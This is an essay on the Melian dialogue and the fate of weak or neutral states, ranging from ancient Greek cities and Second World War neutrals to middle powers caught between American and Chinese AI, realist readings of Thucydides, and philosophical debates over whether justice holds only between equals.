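Sweden was in a worse position than Norway by the summer of 1940, since Germany controlled the land and sea around most of it. It stayed out of the war by giving each side much of what it wanted. The Swedes sold Germany iron ore and let German soldiers travel to and from occupied Norway by rail. In 1941 they let an armed division cross to Finland. They also leased a large part of their merchant fleet to Britain, sold it ball bearings and later trained Norwegian exiles as police troops. They ended the troop traffic in August 1943, once Germany was losing.

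Invading Sweden would have taken men Germany needed elsewhere, and the Swedes could have wrecked the mines before the Germans reached them. As long as the ore kept coming, Germany had little to gain by invading. But Swedish neutrality harmed Norwegians, because some of the German soldiers Sweden let travel on its trains were occupying Norway.

Neutrality was easier during the Cold War. E-IR's chapter argues that the Soviet Union could probably have occupied Austria and Finland after 1945, but that their neutrality satisfied its concerns and gave the West a buffer between the two blocs. Each superpower preferred a neutral country to one on the other side. Athens never saw Melos this way because it did not believe Sparta could take the island.

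### What protected the survivors

| State | Who could reach it | Use to the two sides if left alone | What it could withhold | Cost of taking it | What it conceded | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melos, 416 BC | Athens | Little to either | A small tribute | Some months of siege | Friendship, but no tribute | Destroyed |
| Thera, by about 425 BC | Athens | Little to either | A smaller tribute | Probably low | Tribute | Survived as a subject |
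| Corcyra, 433 BC | Corinth and Athens | Kept a large fleet from both | 120 ships and a port | High | Its isolation | Survived, but lost most of its fleet |
| Argos, to 421 BC | Sparta by land, Athens by sea | Kept a large army from both | That army | High | Peace with both | Prospered until it took sides |
| Camarina, 415 BC | Syracuse and Athens | A possible ally for each | Troops and goodwill | High while they fought each other | A little help to Syracuse | Neither side attacked |
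| Denmark, 1807 | Britain by sea, France by land | Kept its fleet from both | Ships that Britain could carry off | Low for Britain | Nothing | Lost its fleet |
| Norway, 1940 | Germany and Britain | Ore route useful mainly to Germany | Its coast and ports | Two months of fighting | Too little for either | Occupied |
| Iceland, 1940 | Britain | A base for whoever came first | Almost nothing | Almost none | Cooperation under protest | Occupied, but kept its government |
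| Iran, 1941 | Britain and the Soviet Union | Oil, and a railway both wanted | Transit and oil | A few days of fighting | Too little, too late | Occupied, and lost its ruler |
| Sweden, 1939–45 | Germany | Trade with both | Ore, and mines it could wreck | Considerable, and rising | Transit, ore and ships | Stayed out |

Being useful was not enough to protect a neutral. Denmark, Norway and Iran each had something a great power badly wanted, and lost their neutrality because of it. An attacker could tow away the Danish ships or run trains on the Iranian railway without the owner's consent. Swedish ore and Argive soldiers were harder to take by force, because their value depended largely on people who would have resisted.

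Rivalry between the powers also mattered more than the presence of two powers. Camarina was safe while the powers courting it were fighting each other, but Iran lost that protection once its neighbours joined forces. A state with neither leverage nor a useful rival to turn to mainly had to decide how much to concede. Thera and Iceland gave way and kept their communities intact, while Melos, which had about as little leverage, refused.

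### Countries between American and Chinese AI

American and Chinese companies build most of the world's leading AI systems, and other countries have to import them or use versions that are free to download. Leicht (2025), in *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?*, considers what this means for "middle powers", advanced economies such as Japan, India, Canada and much of Europe. He thinks the answer depends on what Washington and Beijing decide they are competing for, and sketches three scenarios.

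In a "securitized" world, both powers treat AI as a weapon and share their best models and chips only with trusted partners. A middle power has to choose a patron and win its trust, by ensuring that cutting it off would hurt the patron and by showing that it can guard the technology against spies and smugglers. In a "mercantilist" world, the best scenario for neutrals, both powers sell AI much as producers sell oil. A country with enough money can buy from either, which Leicht compares with India's friendly dealings with both.

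Neutrals face the hardest choice when the two powers follow conflicting doctrines. The United States restricts access to its best systems to protect its lead, while China, unable to close the gap, offers slightly weaker ones cheaply to everyone. A country can pay a high price for the best American systems or settle for the Chinese ones. If it chooses the Chinese systems and the restricted American ones turn out to be vital to its security, it may be too late to switch.

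Leicht adds that restrictions benefit a leader more if AI has great military value, if freely available models stay well behind the best ones, and if American-controlled chips remain scarce. In July 2025 he put the leading open models about half a year behind. Chinese models have since improved rapidly. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that experts say Washington's improvised decisions about access to advanced models have weakened its case to other countries.

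By the summer of 2026 the United States and China were both asking for commitments. The United States had gathered about two dozen countries into Pax Silica, an initiative on supply chains for AI, chips and critical minerals. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan joined both within three weeks, and in October it was still the only country to have done so, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*.

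In August Reuters obtained a draft American letter to 35 governments. The Jerusalem Post reports that officials wrote in it, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," and that members of Pax Silica could not also join initiatives with conflicting expectations. Nobody outside the government knew whether or when officials would send the letter. Beijing was also considering limits on foreign access to some of its own leading models. If it imposes them, the world would move from Leicht's clashing doctrines closer to his securitized world, with less room for neutrals.

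Like Camarina, Kazakhstan has agreements with both rival powers, and each has a reason to keep courting it. It has critical minerals that the United States wants. But both of its national supercomputers run on American chips, and the first opened late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. RUSI describes plans for a $10 billion data centre complex that will need many more of these chips. Washington could therefore do Kazakhstan serious harm without sending soldiers. *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Kemelova, 2026) suggests that Washington had not forced Kazakhstan to choose between the two powers by November.

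The usual threat to these countries is loss of access rather than conquest. Suppose a country values free dealing with both powers at 100 and dependence on one of them at 60. If the punishment for refusing to choose is destruction, worth 0, then by the earlier formula it should refuse only when its chance of escaping punishment is above 60 per cent. If the punishment is a loss of access that leaves it at 50, the threshold falls to (60 − 50) / (100 − 50), or 20 per cent. Loss of access is also reversible, unlike the destruction of Melos, but it becomes more serious as hospitals, power grids and armies come to rely on foreign systems.

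Taking a side does not remove the danger. In June 2026 a US export-control order required Anthropic, an American AI company, to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including users in allied countries, until the government lifted the controls, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recounts.

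### Specialise, align, pool or hedge

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four approaches, each with drawbacks.

A country can specialise in something the AI industry cannot do without. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Its position resembles Swedish ore more than Danish ships, because it depends on skilled people continuing to cooperate. But foreign buyers can acquire other assets without force. Google bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014 for over $500 million, which Chatham House considers a major strategic loss for Britain. Chatham House also thinks energy may give some middle powers their strongest leverage by 2030.

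Alignment means committing to one power in return for access. The United Arab Emirates used its money and energy to become the first foreign partner in the American Stargate data centre project. Chatham House advises any country that does this to get the terms in writing and keep enough expertise of its own to leave, because a junior partner has few options if its patron's priorities change. Corcyra had this problem as the junior partner of Athens at the battle of Sybota.

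Brookings would prefer Europe, Japan and South Korea to pool computing power, research and public purchasing, especially for robotics and critical infrastructure, while each keeps control over how it uses the results. They already supply chip-making equipment and memory that American companies depend on. Brookings advises against threatening to cut off these supplies, because the dependence is mutual and should encourage restraint anyway. This is probably wise, although a supplier's restraint counts for more if everyone knows it could stop supplying.

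Funding is a serious obstacle. Brookings estimates that the effort needs several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national schemes might provide tens of billions. Five American companies may spend over $700 billion in 2026 alone. Noetra, the Japanese project that Brookings would build on, plans to use about 27,500 American-designed chips. The draft letter's wording was also broad enough to cover a coalition that had nothing to do with China. The league that Argos led broke up when one hegemon made some of its members a better offer, and members of a modern league would face the same temptation.

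Hedging means buying from several suppliers and building at home only what is essential. Japan combines American chips and cloud services with its own language models. Chatham House warns that this takes a lot of expertise and may make every supplier suspicious. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, is more optimistic about South Korea, Singapore and India. She argues that because the great powers cannot easily verify what each other's AI systems do, countries that both trust can gain influence by testing and certifying those systems. This would give each power a reason to preserve the neutral's position, but only if both want verification.

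Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, published by Carnegie and the Foundation for American Innovation, put less weight on building rival systems. They urge middle powers to secure lasting access to imported AI, adapt their governments and industries to it faster than others do, and control some bottleneck in the world economy so they can keep paying for it. A country that follows this advice may grow rich, but it will depend even more on the suppliers it has to keep friendly.

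Forethought, a research group, considers what happens if AI gives one country overwhelming power. It advises middle powers to keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI advances rapidly. They should then use that leverage to insist that any superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, refuse to help the United States or China disempower them. They would have to make this bargain early, as Corcyra did when it went to Athens while it still had its 120 ships. They would also need a way to check that the finished system would comply.

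## Is the dialogue a lesson in political realism?

Thucydides gives the line about the strong and the weak to unnamed Athenian envoys in the middle of an argument, though people usually quote it as his own judgment of how states behave. Readers have disagreed since antiquity about whether he shared the envoys' view.

Some realists use power and interest only to explain wars and alliances. Others also advise leaders to put the national interest before justice when the two conflict. The Athenian envoys at Melos do both, and Thucydides could have accepted their explanation while thinking their advice disastrous.

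### Dionysius, Hobbes and Grote

The earliest surviving detailed criticism of the dialogue is by Dionysius of Halicarnassus, a Greek teacher of rhetoric who worked in Rome in the late first century BC. In his essay *On Thucydides* he went through the dialogue reply by reply and disliked most of what the Athenians said. He wrote that their statement about justice and strength would suit a barbarian king addressing Greeks, but not Athenians addressing Greeks they had freed from Persia. Their contempt for oracles also shocked him, because Athens prided itself on following the gods.

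Dionysius was judging whether the words fitted the speakers, and he did not believe that generals from the most civilised city in Greece had talked like this. He pointed out that Thucydides was in exile and had not heard them. He also suspected that Thucydides bore Athens a grudge for banishing him and may have used the speech to make everyone hate the city, since people take an envoy's opinions for those of the city that sent him.

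It is hard to believe that Thucydides held a grudge against Athens, since he also wrote down Pericles' funeral speech, the most famous praise of the city. But Dionysius had noticed something real about the envoys at Melos. They do not claim that Athens deserved its empire, whereas Athenians who defend it elsewhere in the history usually do. The envoys who spoke at Sparta in 432, for example, recalled the Persian Wars and said that Athens treated its subjects more justly than its power obliged it to (1.73–77).

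Thomas Hobbes made his point about the generals' orders in reply to Dionysius, in the essay that introduces his translation of Thucydides. He also complained that Dionysius wanted history to please its hearers, when its purpose was to instruct them by telling the truth.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes named competition, distrust and glory as the three main causes of quarrel. They closely resemble the interest, fear and honour that the Athenians cited to explain their empire in a speech at Sparta, sixteen years before the siege of Melos. That speech, rather than the Melian dialogue, is therefore the clearest link between Thucydides and Hobbes's own theory. Hobbes also wanted a sovereign powerful enough to stop the strong from doing as they like.

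George Grote, the Victorian historian of Greece, thought the dialogue was mostly Thucydides' own composition, based on a few points the speakers may really have made. Unlike Dionysius, he thought Thucydides had an artistic reason for writing it, which was to show Athens at its most arrogant just before the Sicilian expedition ruined it. In 1907 the classicist Francis Cornford went further in *Thucydides Mythistoricus*, arguing that Thucydides had shaped his account of the whole war like a tragedy, in which success leads to arrogance and arrogance to disaster.

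### What realist theorists took from Thucydides

In the twentieth century, scholars of international relations made Thucydides a founder of realism, but the leading theorists took surprisingly little from Melos.

Hans Morgenthau's *Politics Among Nations* was the most influential realist textbook of the years after 1945. In the opening chapter of its later editions, Morgenthau credits Thucydides with the maxim that identity of interests is the surest of bonds, between states as between individuals. The maxim comes from a speech by Corinthian envoys urging Sparta's allies to go to war (1.124). Morgenthau thus attributed a speaker's words to Thucydides himself, as people do with the line from Melos.

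Kenneth Waltz, in *Man, the State, and War* (1959), sorted the causes of war into human nature, the character of particular states, and the lack of any authority above states. He cited Thucydides for the third, quoting the remark that the growth of Athenian power alarmed the Spartans and forced them into war (1.23). Thucydides makes this remark in his own voice, but it is about two great powers and has no bearing on how either should treat a small island.

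Robert Gilpin built a theory of hegemonic war on the same remark, chiefly in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981). In his theory, a leading state sets up an order that suits it. Another state's power grows faster until the order no longer matches the distribution of power, and a great war then decides who will lead. Gilpin asked whether modern scholars knew anything about the behaviour of states that Thucydides had not. He also used the motives of fear, honour and interest, again from the speech at Sparta.

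Robert Keohane, a critic of realism, summarized it fairly in his 1983 essay *Theory of World Politics*. He found three of its assumptions already in Thucydides: states are the main actors, they seek power as an end or as a means, and they behave more or less rationally. In *Ways of War and Peace* (1997), Michael Doyle used more of Thucydides' history than the others did, including the Melos episode. Doyle reads Thucydides as a cautious realist who thinks that states live in constant danger of war and cannot rely on one another's morals, but that leaders and constitutions affect what states do.

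A more recent essay from CIRSD, a policy centre in Belgrade, also bases Thucydides' standing as the first realist on his account of why the war began. Melos is famous among students more because the dialogue is taught in class. Richard Betts's reader *Conflict After the Cold War*, for example, opens its part on realism with the dialogue, ahead of Machiavelli and Hobbes. The passage is short and dramatic and needs little background, which makes it easy to teach. An excerpt that stops at the fall of the city leaves out what the Athenians did next.

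A reader can accept one of the two passages and reject the other. Gilpin's theory predicts trouble when a rising power overtakes a leading one, and it would be just as plausible if Athens had left Melos alone.

### After Melos, Sicily

Thucydides says that he made his speakers say what he thought each situation called for, while keeping as close as he could to the general sense of what they had really said (1.22). He therefore had a large part in the wording at Melos, but he was writing what Athenian envoys in that position would say. Morley observes in *Thucydides Traps* that most of the general statements modern readers quote from the history come from its characters, many of them devious.

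Those who doubt that Thucydides agreed with the envoys point to what follows the dialogue. He records the killings and the arrival of the settlers, and in the next sentence says that the Athenians decided that same winter to conquer Sicily, most of them with no idea of its size or population (6.1). Later editors added the division between Books 5 and 6 that now separates the two sentences.

The Athenians then did nearly everything that their envoys had warned the Melians against. Nicias, the general who had raided Melos in 426, begged the assembly not to fall in love with what was far away. The Athenians voted for the expedition, and the younger men had high hopes of coming home safe (6.24). Two years later their fleet was about to escape from Syracuse when the moon was eclipsed. The soothsayers told them to wait twenty-seven days, and Nicias, whom Thucydides calls too fond of divination,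 refused even to discuss leaving sooner (7.50). The Syracusans used the delay to trap them.

During the retreat Nicias told his starving men that he had lived justly and still had hope, and that the gods would surely now pity them (7.77). The Melians had trusted in the gods on much the same grounds. When news of the defeat reached Athens, the citizens turned on the oracle-readers who had encouraged them to hope to conquer Sicily (8.1). The Athenian envoys at Melos had said that people who ruin themselves by hoping turn to oracles and prophecies as a last resort. There are so many echoes that Thucydides very probably intended at least some of them.

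The order of events is weaker evidence than it seems, because Thucydides narrates the war by summers and winters, and the vote on Sicily did come after the fall of Melos. But he chose how much space to give each event. He reports the killing of the men of Scione in a single sentence (5.32) and gives Melos thirty-three chapters.

This does not show that Thucydides thought Athens was being punished. When he explains the failure in Sicily in his own voice (2.65), he blames the decision to attack less than the politicians at home, who were quarrelling over the leadership of the people and mismanaged the expedition after it had sailed. He does not mention Melos there or suggest that the gods were involved. In the same chapter he praises Pericles for advising the Athenians to look after their fleet and not to enlarge the empire during the war. That praise implies a criticism of conquests like Melos,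 but on grounds of prudence, so a realist could make the same criticism.

### The case that he showed power as it is

Other readers reply that, whatever Thucydides thought of the envoys' conduct, he agreed with their description of the world. The passages where he speaks for himself offer good evidence for this. He writes that in early Greece the weaker accepted subjection to the stronger for the sake of gain (1.8). In his account of the civil war at Corcyra, he calls war a violent teacher and says that cities and individuals behave better in peacetime because necessity (*ananke*, the word the envoys use at 5.89) does not press on them (3.82). He expected similar horrors to recur as long as human nature stayed the same.

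Thucydides also has Pericles, whom he admired, make comparable arguments. Pericles tells the Athenians that their empire is like a tyranny, which it may have been wrong to take but is dangerous to let go (2.63).

Thucydides does not comment on the killings at Melos, though he could condemn an atrocity when he wanted to. In 413 some Thracian mercenaries, on their way home under an Athenian commander, attacked the small town of Mycalessus. They killed women, children and even farm animals, and murdered all the boys in a school. Thucydides writes that for its size the town suffered as pitiable a disaster as any in the war (7.30). He may have thought Melos ordinary by comparison, or felt that after such a dialogue he had no need to say more, and nothing in the text favours either reading.

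The sentence at 5.89 is spoken by the Athenian envoys. Thucydides does not state it as his own doctrine, so quoting it as "Thucydides said" misdescribes it. But he also did not believe that justice normally restrains powerful cities. He thought that the strong often dominate the weak, and that Athens ruined itself by wanting too much. These beliefs are compatible, since people who describe power accurately may still misjudge how much of it they have. Nobody can show from what he wrote whether he also thought the attack on Melos was wrong.

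### Critics of the realist Thucydides

Much of the modern criticism is aimed at theorists like Waltz, who explain a state's behavior by its position among other states rather than by its own characteristics.

In *The Use and Abuse of Thucydides in International Relations* (1994), Laurie Johnson Bagby objected that Thucydides cares a great deal about what states are like. He has the Corinthians contrast the restless, inventive Athenians with the slow, cautious Spartans (1.70), and he explains events by the character and words of individual leaders. She reads the way the Athenians talk at Melos as evidence of the condition of Athens in 416, and argues that we should not treat their words as a timeless law.

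A realist can answer that character affects only the timing and manner of what a state does. The cautious Spartans also went to war to protect their position, and they killed the surrendered Plataeans when it suited an ally. This reply is fair for the war as a whole but weaker for Melos, because the relative strength of Athens, Sparta and the island does not explain why Athens ignored the Melians for eight years and then sent 38 ships.

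Richard Ned Lebow's criticism, in *Thucydides the Constructivist* (2001) and later work, concerns the kind of power Athens had. Constructivists hold that states' interests depend on shared ideas about who they are and what is acceptable. Lebow distinguishes *hegemonia*, leadership that others accept and honour, from *arche*, rule by control. Athens slid from leadership into control, and a city that rules this way has to keep showing its strength. On this reading, the envoys feared looking weak because of how Athens ruled, and a leader whose allies followed it willingly could have left Melos alone.

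Realists reply that goodwill is useful but ships matter more. The revolts came in a wave after the disaster in Sicily, and that timing supports the realists, but Lebow better explains why so many of Athens's allies wanted to leave.

Hayward Alker's *The Dialectical Logic of Thucydides' Melian Dialogue* (1988) rewrites the exchange in a notation for formal disputation devised by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. In such a disputation, one side asserts something, the other may deny it, challenge it or draw a distinction, and a claim stands only until someone answers it. On this reading, the line about the strong and the weak is a claim that the Melians go on to contest, and Thucydides leaves the reader to judge how well each side has argued.

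A realist will say that the Athenians did not need to win the debate, because they had an army outside the walls. That is true, and it explains why the city fell, but it does not make the Athenians' argument any better. Alker's notation can show which claims went unanswered, but an unanswered claim may still be false.

In his 2003 article *Why International Relations Theorists Should Stop Reading Thucydides*, David Welch objected to how theorists used the history, not to the history itself. He thought they treated it as an authority, found in it whatever they already believed, and used it to make modern theories sound like ancient wisdom. Realists can accept this criticism with little damage to their theory, since it has to be tested against the record of many wars. Welch seems right that one war fought 2,400 years ago cannot confirm a general law, though it can still supply a counterexample.

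Jonathan Monten's *Thucydides and Modern Realism* (2006) argues that Thucydides explains events largely by the character and internal politics of the cities, and so contradicts the theorists who claim him as a predecessor. But it adds that Waltz had changed the purpose of his theory. In *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz tried to explain only patterns that recur among great powers, such as the tendency to balance against the strongest, and left the decisions of particular governments to other theories. The details in Thucydides cannot refute a theory that does not try to explain them. Such a theory also explains very little about Melos, where the outcome depended on the decisions of two governments.

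### Ukraine, Davos and the "Thucydides Trap"

Thucydides' admirers in politics have usually been advisers rather than politicians. Morley lists Henry Kissinger and the neoconservatives around George W. Bush among them, and notes that Colin Powell, Bush's first secretary of state, displayed a quotation attributed to Thucydides that turned out to be fake.

The dialogue returned to the news in February 2025, when President Trump told Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky at the White House that he did not "have the cards". Eisikovits (2025), in *The ancient Greeks realized a sad fact about bullies like Trump*, took from Melos the lesson that might does not make right. An essay on Oxford University Press's blog (2025) called the Athenian arguments "remarkably analogous" to those of Trump and his vice president.

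Washington's tone was certainly similar to that of the Athenians, and so was its demand that the weaker side talk only about its chances. But its position was different, because Russia had invaded Ukraine and the United States was supplying the defence. When Trump said "make a deal or we're out", he was threatening to withdraw that support. Ukraine's problem with Washington was therefore closer to the Melians' problem with Sparta than to their problem with Athens.

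In January 2026, after American forces had seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, the White House adviser Stephen Miller told CNN that the real world "is governed by strength". Patrick quotes this in *The Warmongers Are Getting History All Wrong* as an example of the Athenian envoys' logic at Melos. Miller's remark matches how the envoys described the world, but the dialogue supports it only by showing that some Athenians once said something similar.

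Patrick, who works on global order at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that Athens turned from an accepted leader into a coercive empire and that this led to its ruin. He also thinks the Athenians at Sparta in 432 brought war on themselves by declaring that the weaker had always been subject to the stronger. But Thucydides writes that the Spartans voted for war less because their allies' arguments had persuaded them than because they feared the growth of Athenian power, seeing most of Greece already under Athenian control (1.88). Patrick's larger point still holds, since the Spartans feared an Athens that subjected other cities.

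Mark Carney quoted the line at Davos later that January. In the official text from the office of the Prime Minister of Canada, he says that people present the aphorism as inevitable, as "the natural logic of international relations reasserting itself", and that countries respond by going along in the hope that compliance will buy safety. "Well, it won't," he says. (The transcript from the World Economic Forum (2026) has him say that the strong "can do what they can", which is presumably a slip of the tongue.)

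Carney cites the sentence to resist it. He accepts much of it as description and tells his audience to stop pretending that the rules still work as advertised, but he rejects the advice to submit. He wants middle powers to combine, because a country that bargains alone with a hegemon bargains from weakness. He also wants democracies to cooperate on AI so that they need not choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud-computing companies). Morley finds a precedent in Woodrow Wilson, who asked in 1918 whether the strong should "do as they will and the weak suffer without redress".

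The story of Melos does not support Carney's warning about compliance. Thera, which seems to have accepted terms like those offered to the Melians, survived. The Mytileneans' complaint in Thucydides that Athens had dealt with its allies a few at a time better supports his case for combining. The Melians had no one to combine with. Canada, as Carney points out, has energy, minerals and capital that others want, so it is much less like Melos than the quotation implies.

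China's leader Xi Jinping used Thucydides for another purpose when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. *‘The Thucydides Trap’ could trap Trump* (Comerford, 2026) reports that Xi asked whether the two countries could "transcend the so-called 'Thucydides Trap'". The American political scientist Graham Allison popularised this phrase for the danger of war between a rising power and an established one. It comes from the remark about Spartan fear that Waltz and Gilpin used, and does not concern small states. China and the United States might escape the trap and still divide the smaller countries between them.

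### Rubio on the Pnyx

On 7 October 2026 the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, spoke on the Pnyx, the hill in Athens where the citizens' assembly used to meet. He called for the "unapologetic pursuit of national power" (Gazis, 2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US Secretary of State Marco Rubio applies classical Greek lessons* describes his main theme as *thumos*, or spiritedness, which he thought the West had lost. Rubio defended national sovereignty and the willingness to use force, and urged Europeans to rearm.

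In the passages that drew most comment, Rubio appealed to the character of the Greeks rather than to any argument in Thucydides. He praised their "fierce individuality and relentless ambition", their daring and their impatience with limits. In Thucydides, the Corinthians say nearly the same of the Athenians (1.70), calling them innovators who are daring beyond their strength. But they say it to frighten the Spartans, and they end by remarking that such people were born to have no peace themselves and to allow none to anyone else.

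Watson (2026), in *Rubio of Athens*, welcomed Rubio's speech and answered the charge that talk of Western civilisation leads to bloodshed. He argued that the Western tradition at its best is pluralistic, since Greek philosophers and Jewish prophets disagreed sharply and both belong to it. Curtis Dozier, in Salon's *Rubio’s Greece speech is MAGA’s latest classical cover story* (2026), accused the administration of borrowing ancient prestige to make its brutality look noble.

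Other critics brought in Thucydides. Wasserman (2026), a retired CIA analyst, replied in *The Greeks Had a Word for Trump's America* that the Greeks also had the word *hubris*, for excessive pride. He reads Thucydides as showing that hubris brought Athens down, because the city alienated its allies by demanding ever more tribute and then followed the ambitious Alcibiades to Sicily. This is a shorter version of Cornford's tragic reading, and it has the same weakness. Thucydides certainly shows overconfidence, but he attributes the defeat to rivalry among the politicians and adds that Athens held out for years after losing its fleet in Sicily.

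Psaropoulos (2026), in *What Trump and Rubio didn't learn from Thucydides*, contends that interests and coercion cannot hold together an empire founded on values. But Athens held such an empire together this way for more than sixty years, from when it forced Naxos back into the alliance until it surrendered in 404 BC. A more defensible claim would be that such an empire needs constant strength and quickly loses its subjects when that strength fails.

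None of these replies depends on the example of Melos, though the setting of the speech invited the comparison. The assembly voted for the Sicilian expedition on the Pnyx, and if Bosworth is right that the citizens also decided what to do with the captured Melians, they very probably did so there too.

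## Does justice hold only between equals in power?

The Athenian envoys offer no argument for their claim at 5.89 that justice depends on equal compulsion, and treat it as something everybody knows. Several later philosophers did argue for this claim or a similar one, and had to decide what it implies for people too weak to be worth bargaining with.

### Glaucon's bargain

About forty years after the siege, Plato had his brother Glaucon make such an argument in the second book of the *Republic*. Glaucon does not believe it, but he states it as strongly as he can because he wants Socrates to refute it.

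He says that doing wrong to others is naturally good for whoever does it and suffering wrong is bad, but that people lose more by suffering it than they gain by doing it. People who have experienced both, and cannot do wrong without also suffering it, therefore agree to give up both. They make laws and call whatever the laws require "just". Justice is a compromise between the best position, doing wrong without punishment, and the worst, suffering it without being able to take revenge.

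Suppose doing wrong is worth 5 and suffering it is worth −10. Someone who does both ends up at −5, and gains from an agreement that leaves everyone at 0. A man strong enough to do wrong and never suffer it already has 5, and Glaucon says he would be mad to agree. Someone who can only suffer wrong is at −10 and would agree at once, but he has nothing to give up in return. At Melos the Athenians thought they were in the strong man's position, and the Melians were close to the helpless man's.

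Glaucon adds a story about a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible. The shepherd uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon claims that anyone else with the ring would behave much the same.

Socrates spends most of the *Republic* answering Glaucon. He argues that justice is a healthy order in a person's own soul, so a man who gets away with everything has still ruined himself. If that is true, the balance of power is irrelevant, but the argument will convince only people who accept Plato's psychology. An argument in the first book applies more directly to Athens. Socrates says that even a gang of robbers will achieve nothing if its members keep wronging one another. Athens likewise needed rowers who trusted it and allies who sent ships. But this gives the strong a reason to be just only to people they need, which Glaucon's account already allows.

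### Hume and the creatures who cannot resist

The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that justice, by which he mainly meant respect for property and promises, gets all its authority from its usefulness. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) he tests this by imagining conditions in which justice would be useless. If nature supplied everything in abundance, nobody would need property. In a famine or a shipwreck, people would ignore property rights to stay alive.

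He then imagines rational creatures living among us who are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He says the laws of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice. They would keep their possessions only by our permission, and only our compassion would protect them. In *Hume on Resentment*, the philosopher Annette Baier explains that for Hume true society exists only among rough equals, whose interests shape the conventions that create duties of justice.

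Hume did not recommend treating other people this way. He says that their superiority over the American Indians "tempted" Europeans to imagine that they stood in this relation, and that Europeans threw off the restraints of justice and even humanity. He describes the subjection of women in many countries as a similar tyranny.

Hume's view excuses Athens less than it may seem to. He holds that the duty of humanity does not depend on power, so killing men who had surrendered was wrong however weak they were. His condition for removing the duty of justice is also much stricter than the envoys', because the weaker party must be incapable of all resistance, and the Melians resisted for months. But he says in the next part of the same book that this duty is weaker between nations than between individuals, because nations can more easily manage without one another. A follower of Hume could therefore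 say that Athens owed Melos some justice, though less than one Athenian owed another.

As Baier notes, Hume's creatures are rational enough to resent their low status, but they cannot do anything about it. This is a difficulty for Hume because people feel resentment when they think someone has wronged them, and whether someone has wronged them does not seem to depend on whether they can hit back. Hume could answer that we would wrong the creatures by being cruel, and that this is a failure of humanity. That answer does not cover cases without cruelty. If the Athenians had taken the island's silver every year and treated everyone politely, the Melians would still have thought that they had lost something that belonged to them.

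### Nietzsche on the Melian dialogue

In section 92 of *Human, All Too Human* (1878), Friedrich Nietzsche writes that justice begins between parties of roughly equal power, and that Thucydides understood this correctly in the terrible conversation between the Athenians and the Melians. Like many later readers, he attributes the Athenian envoys' opinion to Thucydides himself. Nietzsche reasons that when neither side is clearly stronger, a fight would only damage both, so they start to negotiate, and each gives up what it values less for what it values more. Justice is therefore at first a kind of trade, and he counts revenge and gratitude as trades too.

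In Nietzsche's account, people came to see just actions as unselfish because they forgot the calculation behind them and for centuries taught their children to admire such actions. He still held this view nine years later, when in *On the Genealogy of Morality* he referred back to the passage and added that a balance of power is the precondition of all contracts and therefore of all law.

Even if this history is right, it does not settle what justice now requires. Writing may have begun as a way to keep accounts, but people now also use it for poems. Nietzsche himself says that people have long since learned to value fairness for itself, and someone with that habit may well be fair to a party who cannot retaliate.

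In his next section, on the rights of the weaker, Nietzsche observes that a besieged city that has to submit can still burn itself down and so deprive the conqueror of something he wants. That gives the city a little power, and with it some modest rights. On this view, the weaker party's rights extend as far as the stronger believes it to be valuable or hard to subdue. Sweden had this kind of power in 1940 because it could wreck its iron mines. Melos had farmland and harbours, which it could not have ruined for long.

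### Justice as mutual advantage

*Morals by Agreement* (1986), by the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier, is the most careful modern defence of this family of views. Gauthier argues that people who care only about their own aims have reason to accept moral limits on what they do, because each does better when all accept the limits. This is justice as mutual advantage, the view that duties of justice hold only between parties able to help or harm one another.

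Suppose two parties can produce 100 together, but only 30 and 20 alone. Cooperation adds 50, and splitting that gain equally leaves them with 55 and 45. Now suppose the stronger party could attack and end up with 90 after its losses in the fighting, leaving the weaker with nothing. Agreement then adds only 10, and the same rule gives the stronger party 95 and the weaker 5. If the stronger party would lose nothing by fighting, agreement adds nothing, so they have nothing to bargain over.

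Gauthier tries to rule out the second calculation. In his theory, bargaining must start from a position in which nobody has gained by making others worse off than they would have been without him. Athens could not then count what it might take by siege, and its offer to spare the Melians in return for tribute would not be a benefit. Gauthier argues that the strong should accept this starting point because people do not willingly keep agreements forced on them. That is a good reason for a party that needs willing partners, but a weak one for a party that can enforce its terms with a garrison. "Among unequals, one party may benefit most by coercing the other," Gauthier acknowledges, and his theory gives that party no reason to refrain.

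Brian Barry, a British political philosopher, made the best-known objection in *Theories of Justice* (1989). If justice is a bargain for mutual benefit, it leaves out everyone who has nothing to offer in exchange, such as people with severe disabilities or future generations. Gauthier largely accepts this, writing that such people "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Barry thought it showed that the theory was about something other than justice. People ordinarily think that justice matters most where power is very unequal, because the weaker side then has nothing else to appeal to.

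Barry also thought that agreements whose terms reflect each side's strength would be unstable, because whoever grows stronger has reason to demand new terms. The treaties between Athens and Sparta were like this, and each lasted about as long as the conditions that had produced it. Barry's alternative is impartiality, by which terms are just if nobody who wants a reasonable agreement could reasonably reject them. A Melian could reasonably reject a choice between tribute and death.

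A defender of mutual advantage can say that Barry assumes what he needs to prove, since the ordinary idea of justice may be confused and what the strong owe the helpless may really be kindness. But then a Melian who asked for kindness and was refused would have had no complaint, because people can hope for kindness but cannot claim it.

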